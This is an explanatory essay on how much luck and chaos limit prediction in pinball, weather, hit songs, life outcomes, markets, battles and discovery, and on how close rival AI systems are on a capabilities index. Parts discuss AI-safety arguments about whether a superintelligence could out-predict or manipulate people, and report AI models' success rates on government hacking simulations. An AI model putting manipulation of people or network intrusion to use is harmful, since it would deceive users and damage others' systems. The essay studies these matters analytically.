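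Greater intelligence can also reveal what is worth measuring. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes uncertainty about whether one is considering the right variables. In roulette, the tilt of the table was one of the right variables. Small and Tse recount that the mathematician Edward Thorp studied wheels in Las Vegas and reported in 1969 that a tilt of 0.2 degrees was enough to keep the ball from dropping off a large part of the rim. About a third of the wheels were tilted at least that much. Gamblers who had never thought about tilt would have attributed its effects to luck.

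### The case for hard limits

Better instruments and better thinking cannot remove all of this uncertainty. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a report for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that is still subject to the laws of physics. In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace wrote that a vast enough intellect could calculate the entire future if it knew every force and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson answer that nobody can measure positions exactly, and that some systems are **chaotic**, which means that small errors grow exponentially and an approximate measurement soon becomes useless.

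Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. He leaves out most of the pinball table and keeps three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps L of 5 centimetres. The ball bounces between the disks without friction. Suppose the forecast of where the ball will strike a disk is off by a small distance e:

- Because the disk is round, the ball meets a surface whose angle differs from the forecast by at least e/R (in radians).
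- The ball bounces off like light from a mirror, which doubles the error in its direction to 2e/R.
- By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is at least 2eL/R away from its predicted path.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. The ball might then miss a disk that it was forecast to hit in the centre. The table shows the same calculation for other starting errors.

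| Error at the start | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetre | 4 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 7 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 11 |
| The width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 12 |

A measurement a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by only about four bounces. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Two rivals with very unequal instruments could therefore forecast almost equally far ahead. In the pinball post on its blog, AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might predict better than people after eight bounces, but not after more than twelve.

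The exact number is open to question. Heninger bases it partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a steel pinball, the principle alone would allow a far smaller error, around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The constant jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks is a more plausible obstacle. The difference hardly affects the argument, because even an error of 10⁻¹⁷ metres would grow to 2 centimetres after about 22 bounces.

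AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Heninger and Johnson, concludes that some tasks have a low skill ceiling for any intelligence. It compares three games. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that people already play it perfectly. Chess is hard enough that computers have far surpassed people. In pinball, no person or computer can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

They suspect that human behaviour, like pinball, is partly unpredictable. Neurons can behave chaotically, and where they do, even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. That could make people harder to manipulate. But they accept that much of what people do is predictable, and that a chaotic system can have predictable averages. A manipulator who only needs most people to respond to flattery would not have to forecast any individual's thoughts.

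### Prediction and control

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects that Heninger's calculation describes a ball that nobody touches, whereas skill at pinball lies in controlling the ball. Heninger himself says that professionals catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where it moves chaotically. Branwen says the best players can keep a ball in play for days and are limited mainly by fatigue. If so, skilled players can reach high scores even though nobody can forecast the thirteenth bounce. Branwen adds that Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion from 120 bounces or 1,200, so the number cannot be evidence for it.

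Branwen argues more broadly that fast correction can replace long forecasts. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the player would correct it back to 0.1. The ball could bounce between the disks indefinitely, although without the nudges the same measurement would be useless after four bounces. Branwen gives the example of fusion reactors, where high-speed control systems keep adjusting to hot, extremely chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

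Chaos can help whoever is controlling a system, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. Some chaotic systems take very little intelligence to control. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* mentions the double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. It swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

Control, however, requires an accurate short-term forecast, a way to act on the system, and uninterrupted contact with it. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* notes that anyone trying to control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew. On a real pinball table, the flippers do not reach the disks. Branwen points out that someone who cared only about the score could use a magnet or tamper with the machine, but contest rules usually forbid this.

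Heninger was therefore wrong to infer that players cannot plan to do consistently well if they cannot predict the ball. His limit still applies to someone who has to bet on the ball without touching it, or who cannot keep it out of the chaotic area. Recognising such situations is a useful skill. *Applications of Chaos* (2024), a blog post Heninger wrote with Hastings Greer, argues that a practical use of chaos theory is to show which solutions cannot work, so that people don't waste time and money on them.

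Control reduces the noise in contests between near-equal rivals. If two excellent pinball players both keep the ball out of the chaotic area, luck has less effect on who wins, as it does when chess players stop making mistakes. Heninger says this makes the game boring, and he guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls after repeated use to bring the chaos back.

### How much room is left above humans?

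Prediction has limits, but people may not be close to them. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaotic systems are common and planning requires predicting them, then humans should not be able to plan successfully either, yet they do. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that science and technology will keep advancing.

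Heninger and Johnson concede much of this. They write that there are undoubtedly many tasks that could be done much better than humans do them, and that "intelligence gives some advantage even when there is chaos". A superintelligence could be better at predicting the averages of a chaotic system, or find patterns that people have missed. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* also grants that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, so not every chaotic system is truly unpredictable. It gives the example of pinball, where an AI could beat people by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. This is close to Branwen's own view.

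A narrower but still important case for hard limits remains. Some forecasts are impossible for everyone, and a competitor who depends on one of them and cannot intervene will succeed or fail by luck. How often that happens depends on the activity and cannot be determined from the pinball calculation.

### Does ability matter less over long horizons?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that better reasoning helps less and less as plans extend further into the future. A sophisticated forecaster can easily beat a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but over longer ones both get worse until the sophisticated forecast is no better than the rule of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are neither so easy that a rule of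 thumb will do nor so hard that effort is wasted.

They apply this to two imaginary companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, because an engineer's work can be tested when it is finished. A company's strategy may take years to show results, and those results depend on many people who are hard to predict. An AI chief executive would therefore have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

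Their evidence is the average scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. Judging from the scores, the scale has an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
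| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Chief executives and politicians, who make the longest-term decisions, score lower than the professionals but earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if reasoning ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Given what companies pay their chief executives, they could presumably have hired more intelligent ones.

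The data only weakly support the claim. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, although running a large company presumably involves more people and longer plans. Medical schools also select students largely on academic results, which would raise doctors' scores whether or not the extra ability made them better doctors. A more direct test would compare how well cleverer and less clever people perform in the same job.

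In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos*, Heninger and Johnson offer another explanation for the scores: companies may have to trade intelligence against other useful qualities, such as charisma. They also object to measuring difficulty by time alone, without considering how chaotic the system is. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but a pinball's path becomes unpredictable within moments.

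Their main correction is that each further increase in intelligence brings a smaller benefit, but doing as well as possible in a chaotic situation may still require great ability, because good rules of thumb can be very hard to find. They therefore think Barak and Edelman have shown that a superintelligence's advantage over people may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

Diminishing returns to reasoning ability could matter more between two AI rivals than between AI and people. If both AIs have reached the point where better reasoning improves results only slightly, even a large difference in their ability might produce only a small difference in their results, and ordinary noise could outweigh it.

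### Opponents who randomise

A competitor can also create randomness on purpose, and greater intelligence can't always remove it. Suppose Ann plays rock-paper-scissors against Ben, who secretly rolls a die each round to choose among the three options with equal probability. Whatever Ann plays, one of Ben's options beats it, one loses to it and one ties, so on average she wins a third of the rounds and loses a third. A superintelligence that had studied every game Ben ever played would do no better. Over 100 rounds, the difference between the two players' win totals would have a standard deviation of about eight, all due to luck.

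The strategy that protects Ben also prevents him from beating a weak opponent on average. If Ann plays rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, Ben could win half of the rounds and lose a quarter by always playing paper. But that would give him a pattern too, which Ann could notice and exploit by switching to scissors. Equilibrium strategies in poker involve the same trade-off.

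Randomising works only if the opponent cannot discover the choice in time to respond. Branwen mentions that the Ishikawa laboratory used a high-speed camera and a robotic hand to win at rock-paper-scissors. The robot detects the shape the human opponent's hand is forming and responds before the person notices a delay, so it does not need to guess what the person is thinking. Ben's source of randomness also has to be secure. A rival with a copy of an AI system might run the copy to see what the original would choose, unless the choice depended on a random number that the rival did not have. As far as anyone knows, no intelligence could predict numbers generated from radioactive decay.

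This sort of randomness matters more between rivals than against nature because nature does not respond to being predicted. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a 1950 passage in which Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, asks whether the scientist is fighting a Manichaean devil, which actively opposes order, or an Augustinian devil, which is merely the absence of order. A tossed coin is Augustinian, since measuring it more accurately does not make it harder to predict. A rival is Manichaean, and can hide information, change habits or start choosing at random.

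Better prediction can therefore make a contest more random. Ben has more reason to roll a die against someone who notices every pattern than against someone who notices none. As rivals get better at predicting each other, they may make more of their hidden or simultaneous choices at random. This does not apply to chess, where both players see every move and the best move is still best even if the opponent expects it.

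Randomising protects a competitor only from being outguessed. Suppose a raider can attack any of ten gates and the defender has one guard. If the defender places the guard at random, the guard will catch the raider one time in ten. Neither side can improve its odds by thinking harder about which gate to choose, but a defender who is clever enough to post more guards or manage with fewer gates can. With five guards, the defender would catch the raider half the time.

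## Where is irreducible randomness large, and where is it small?

Some activities leave much more to chance than others, however capable the competitors are. The most direct way to compare them is to ask how often the result would differ if the same competitors met again under the same conditions. If one side wins with probability p, two such meetings have different winners with probability

2p(1 − p)

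Irreducible randomness is zero when the result is certain and peaks at 50% when each side wins half the time. It is practically zero for a chess engine against a beginner and 50% for two perfect backgammon players.

Nobody can rerun a childhood or a battle to see how much the outcome varies, so the best substitute is usually the share of the variance in outcomes that the best available forecast leaves unexplained. That share is one minus the forecast's R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The unexplained share overstates irreducible randomness if a better forecast could explain more of the variance.

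### Proofs and break-ins

A proof-checking program such as Lean tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Two people who check the same file with the same version will get the same answer, barring a computer fault, so the result contains almost no noise.

The search for a proof is much less predictable. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, two attempts have different results 42% of the time. But ten independent attempts produce at least one valid proof 97% of the time, and the checker easily rejects the failures. More attempts therefore remove most of the luck, unless the model keeps failing for the same reason.

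Breaking into a computer network also has a clear test of success, and the owner of a simulated network can reset it and run the attack again. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At those rates, two attempts by the first version would have different results 42% of the time, compared with 48% for the newer version. The better model was slightly less predictable because its chance of success was closer to 50%.

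Results were much more consistent on the institute's hardest simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 and 12 completed runs, respectively. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty, so twelve successes don't prove that a model always succeeds. Still, the results suggest that luck matters mainly when a model's ability is close to what the target requires.

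The time taken varied much more than the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but its median time was 15.4 hours. If two copies of the model raced to break into identical networks, both would probably succeed, and luck would decide which finished first.

These results apply only to a target that does not respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Active defenders could notice an intruder and change the network during the attack, so the result would also depend on their skill and luck.

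### Weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists cannot rerun the atmosphere, so they run a computer model of it twice from slightly different starting points and see how long the two runs stay alike. In 1966 Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar limit of about two weeks on detailed forecasts to an extrapolation from that figure.

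If errors only doubled steadily, each halving of the starting error would gain the same five days, as with the pinball, so steady doubling alone would set no fixed limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a stricter limit. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the large systems. Each improvement in measurement therefore gains less time than the one before. If the first halving gained four days, the second two and the third one, continuing the pattern forever would never gain more than eight days in total.

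Lorenz's model left out some important atmospheric processes, and later estimates of the forecasting limit are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies, nearly identical runs of detailed models took about 17 days to diverge fully outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts preserves some skill for about 23 days. AI Impacts is therefore too strict when it calls prediction more than ten days ahead impossible.

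AI models have changed both weather forecasting and the debate about its limits. They learn how the atmosphere changes over a short step, often 6 to 24 hours, from about forty years of past weather, and repeat the step to forecast further ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based models on many measures for up to two weeks ahead, using far less computing power.

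Yet Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that standard AI models fail to reproduce the **butterfly effect** in the strict sense, which is the especially fast growth of tiny errors in physics-based models. They attribute this to training data that omit small, fast-changing features. The models learn the average effect of those features on large weather systems but do not reproduce the errors that the features would spread.

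They tested this explanation on four published versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, each with a different time step. The version with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with a one-hour step, which had learned from more rapid changes, behaved more like the real atmosphere but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its mistakes have more chances to build up. But in experiments on a much simpler artificial system, models that learned only from the slow, large-scale variables also forecast better than models that learned from all the variables.

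Vonich and Hakim asked whether a better starting point could keep a forecast useful beyond two weeks. They ran GraphCast, another AI model, from the recorded weather on a date in 2020 and compared the forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, applied them and repeated the process. Over 732 starting times, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 dates, they used more precise calculations, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

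However, Vonich and Hakim could find those starting points only because they already knew what the weather would be. Many of the changes probably also compensated for flaws in GraphCast, since the same starting points reduced the error by at most 21% in Pangu-Weather. And if GraphCast, like other AI models, lacks the butterfly effect, a starting point that works for a month in GraphCast might not work for a month in the real atmosphere. It is not yet known whether anyone can find such starting points in time to make a real forecast.

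Forecasters conventionally call a forecast useful while its correlation with the actual weather, measured as departures from the seasonal average, is at least 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, 64% of the variance is still unexplained (R² = 0.36). The AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested fall to that level after about nine days. Two rivals who have to choose a dry day a month ahead are therefore both guessing, apart from what they know about the season.

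### Hit songs

Music critics and record companies have long struggled to predict hits. To find out whether they were at fault, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the history of an artificial music market several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), which nobody can do with the real market.

Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most recruited from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. One group chose independently, and each song's share of that group's downloads served as the measure of its quality. Music Lab randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every world.

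The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most popular at the top, which made popularity more conspicuous. In both, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment.

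The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* (2007) that a song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success. The song ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another.

The likely cause is a **compounding lead**, an advantage that makes the next advantage easier to win. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each. Each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In this model, known as Pólya's urn, every final split is equally likely, so one song ends up with at least 90% of the downloads in a fifth of runs. Adding listeners does not make an even split more likely. If 1,000 listeners chose independently instead, each song would almost always get between 47%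 and 53% of the downloads.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this unpredictability, because identical songs and similar audiences produced different hits. A forecaster who saw the first few hundred downloads could presumably do better, since by then much of the luck would already have happened. Someone could also try to influence the result by giving listeners false information about popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes an experiment in which this weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and reduced downloads overall.

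Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and conversations between friends. But companies in real markets can also spend money to correct a bad start. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a market can magnify early luck, but much weaker evidence of how much luck there is in the real music business. A later version with 2,930 participants from a rather different population gave similar results.

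### Individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well anyone could predict what would happen to particular families. The challenge used repeated surveys of the families of several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The six outcomes to predict, all at age 15, included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Competitors saw these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for others.

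None of the 160 teams predicted the six outcomes well. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entry. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so the choice of method made little difference.

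A forecast with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. About 6% of the families had been evicted. Suppose a forecaster could identify a tenth of families with a 22% risk, while the rest had a risk of about 4%. The forecast's R² would be only 0.05, but the fivefold difference in risk could help a charity decide whom to assist. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* also warns that R² values are hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes that differ greatly in how common they are.

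Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the predictions of grades failed. They interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. They divide a forecast's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = variance among people who look identical in the data + squared error in estimating those people's average

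They call the first part irreducible error and the second part learning error. Their irreducible error is broader than irreducible noise, because better data could remove some of it.

The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the data ended. Bella (a pseudonym) had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. On a grade scale of 1 to 4, the model predicted 3.15 for Charles (also a pseudonym), who got 1.75. He had spent that term studying in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother stopped this. The survey missed other important facts, such as that an elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school each morning. It also recorded some facts too crudely. One girl's fights with her mother sometimes ended with a call to the police,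 but the lowest answer she could give about their relationship was "not very close".

Learning error comes from having too few people to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, and the training data included only 2,121 children with known grades. Adding more children would reduce only the learning error. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but it could increase the learning error by adding more combinations.

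Lundberg and colleagues do not estimate the size of each part, so nobody knows how much of the 80% is irreducible. Later studies suggest that the failure was not limited to the six outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports training thousands of models for each of hundreds of life outcomes. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and the best models were little better than a very simple one. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) finds the same for births, even with official records covering a whole population.

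People differ in how predictable they are. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be much more accurate when they are made only a day ahead, or when a person's past outcome is a good guide to the next one.

### Market prices

Share prices are hard to predict partly because so many people try. If investors could tell that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and the price would rise at once. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because people find patterns, act on them and so make them disappear.

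In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), the economists Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained several kinds of model on data from 1957 to 2016 on almost 30,000 American shares, and measured how well each predicted monthly returns in years it had not seen. The best neural network had an R² of about 0.4%, so more than 99% of the variance was unexplained.

An R² of 0.4% is far lower than in the Fragile Families Challenge, but it is enough to make money, at least before trading costs. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster this accurate would correctly predict whether a share did better or worse than average about 52% of the time. Over 500 independent predictions, the forecaster would have about a four-in-five chance of being right more often than wrong. But shares tend to move together, so an investor would need many more than 500 shares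 or months to get the same reliability.

Greater ability reduces this noise only for a while. An investor who finds a new pattern can predict slightly more than the others until competitors find it too. The size of price movements is much easier to predict than their direction, because large movements tend to follow large movements. An investor who expects a large movement still does not know whether to buy or sell, so competition does not remove that pattern in the same way.

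### Battles

One source of luck in battle is who happens to hit whom. Suppose two forces fight until one has no soldiers left, and every surviving soldier on either side is equally likely to cause the next casualty. A force of 105 would beat a force of 100 about 73% of the time, but a force of 1,050 would beat a force of 1,000 about 97% of the time. The luck of individual soldiers averages out in a large battle, much as the luck of single games does in a long match.

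If large battles are unpredictable, the main reason must be accidents that affect many soldiers at once, such as fog, a lost order or a general's mistake. Their effect is hard to measure because each battle happens only once, so historians have to compare battles that differ in terrain, weapons and leadership. The sample is also skewed, because the side that expects to lose often avoids fighting.

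In *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (2020), Fagan and colleagues simulated thousands of alternative versions of the 1940 air campaign between Britain and Germany. They built each one by drawing days at random, with repeats allowed, from the daily records of the fighting, much as Fama and French did with months of fund returns. They could also draw some kinds of day more often to represent different German decisions.

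The results depend on how likely Britain was to win the actual battle. An earlier German start and a steady focus on bombing airfields would have reduced Britain's chance from 50% to less than 10%, or from 98% to 34%. German decisions mattered a great deal in either case. But the study does not establish which starting figure is right, so it leaves open how much luck mattered. Two repeats of the actual battle would have had different winners 50% of the time if Britain's chance was 50%, but only 4% of the time if it was 98%.

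Better intelligence and communications can prevent some accidents, such as lost orders, but they also give each side more reason to hide its plans or choose them at random. It is unclear whether battles have become more or less predictable as a result.

### The timing of discoveries

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or teams, 51 involved three, 17 involved four, and 17 involved five or more. If the first person had not made any one of these discoveries, someone else apparently would have, though perhaps years later.

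The shared discoveries in Merton's list do not show that every discovery is inevitable, because pure chance could produce a similar pattern while leaving more than a third of possible discoveries unmade. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to a thousand apples on a tree, with a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one at random. On average, 368 apples would have no hand on them, 368 would have one, 184 would have two, 61 would have three and 15 would have four. That is three times as many double discoveries as triple ones, close to the ratio of 3.5 in Merton's list.

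Those discoveries would remain available, however. If another thousand people reached into the tree in each generation, only about 5% of the original apples would be untouched after three generations. In this model, a discovery is very likely to happen eventually, but who makes it and when are largely luck.

The same is true over a few years if enough teams are working on a problem. Suppose ten equally good laboratories each have a 10% chance of solving it in any year. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one will succeed within five years. If history ran twice, the two runs would differ on whether anyone had solved it by then only about 1% of the time, but a different laboratory would come first about 90% of the time.

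Better researchers can make a discovery come sooner and make its date less uncertain, but the order in which equally good teams reach it stays just as random. Independent discoveries are probably more common than Merton's list shows, because a scientist who learns that someone else has already published a result may never report finding it too.

### The fields compared

The percentages below come from two different measures, so they give only a rough ranking. "Repeats differ" is how often two repeats would have different results, and "unexplained" is the share of variance that the best available forecast doesn't account for. Both measures describe the noise in each field, not luck's share of competitors' results.

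| Field | Main source of noise | How large it is | Has better ability reduced it? | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Computer faults | Repeats differ almost never | Little left to reduce | Very sure |
| Breaking into a fixed network | Random choices during the attack | Repeats differ 42–48% of the time on The Last Ones, and never did for the two Astra models on Zero Energy | Yes, once ability is well above what the target demands | Good for undefended simulations, but from few runs |
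| Weather | Fast growth of small errors | 64% unexplained after about nine days, and nearly all after three or four weeks | Yes within two weeks, but not clearly beyond | Strong that a limit exists, less sure where it is |
| Hit songs | Early luck that compounds | A top-five song for quality misses the top five for success half of the time | No, except by watching early sales or influencing buyers | Strong for the experiment, weaker for real markets |
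| Individual lives | Later events, missing facts and too few cases | 80–95% unexplained over six years | Very little so far | Strong that prediction is poor, unsure how much is irreducible |
| Monthly share returns | News, and competitors who trade patterns away | More than 99% unexplained | Slightly, until competitors catch up | Strong |
| Battles | Accidents that affect many soldiers at once | Repeats differ anywhere from 4% to 50% of the time in the one example | Unclear | Weak |
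| Whether a discovery happens | Too few people looking | Repeats differ about 1% of the time with ten laboratories over five years | Yes | Moderate, since the figure comes from a model |
| Who makes a discovery first | Small differences in timing | Repeats differ about 90% of the time with ten equal laboratories | Not between equals | Moderate, since the figure comes from a model |

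## How close are rival AI systems, and what separates them in contests?

The paradox of skill applies to AI only where rival systems are close in skill. The most useful public measure of this is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines models' scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That was five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places the two together at the top of the index.

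### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark cannot compare models over several years, because it starts out too hard for all of them and ends up too easy. The method behind the index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

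expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. The effect of a gap on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model that moves from 145 to 150 should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but from 48% to 72% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. A five-point lead is therefore substantial. When Epoch launched the index,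 five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete half of the time.

### How long leaders stay ahead

GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The table covers August 2025 to mid-June 2026. Days in the lead are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

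| Leader | Released | Score | Error range | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 | 49 |
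| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 | Still first in mid-June |

Six of the seven models came from OpenAI, so leads this short are weaker evidence of a close race than they seem. Google held the record for 23 days and OpenAI held it the rest of the time, often by replacing its own best model. The lead passed between companies only twice.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. The best of them in Epoch's June data, the Chinese GLM-5.2, scored 152.7, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different set of benchmarks and calculates a lag of only about three months in early December. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by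 about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three months corresponds to about 3.5 points and six and a half months to about 7.6. Epoch warns that open-weight models may be tuned more aggressively to benchmarks, in which case the true gap is wider.

### Are the gaps larger than the error?

Successive leaders in the table were between half a point and about three and a half points apart, while each error range is 9 to 12 points wide. In June GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. On a plain reading, the ranges are too wide to show who was ahead at any time in those ten months, but the leaders of June 2026 were clearly better than GPT-5.

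That reading is a little too pessimistic, because some errors move all the leading models together. Their ranges all stretch much further up than down, which suggests that Epoch is unsure how far the top of the scale extends as well as where each model sits on it. Refitting the index with new data also moves the models' scores together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. After later updates that autumn, the scores were 169 and 166. Neither model had changed, and the gap had grown by only one point.

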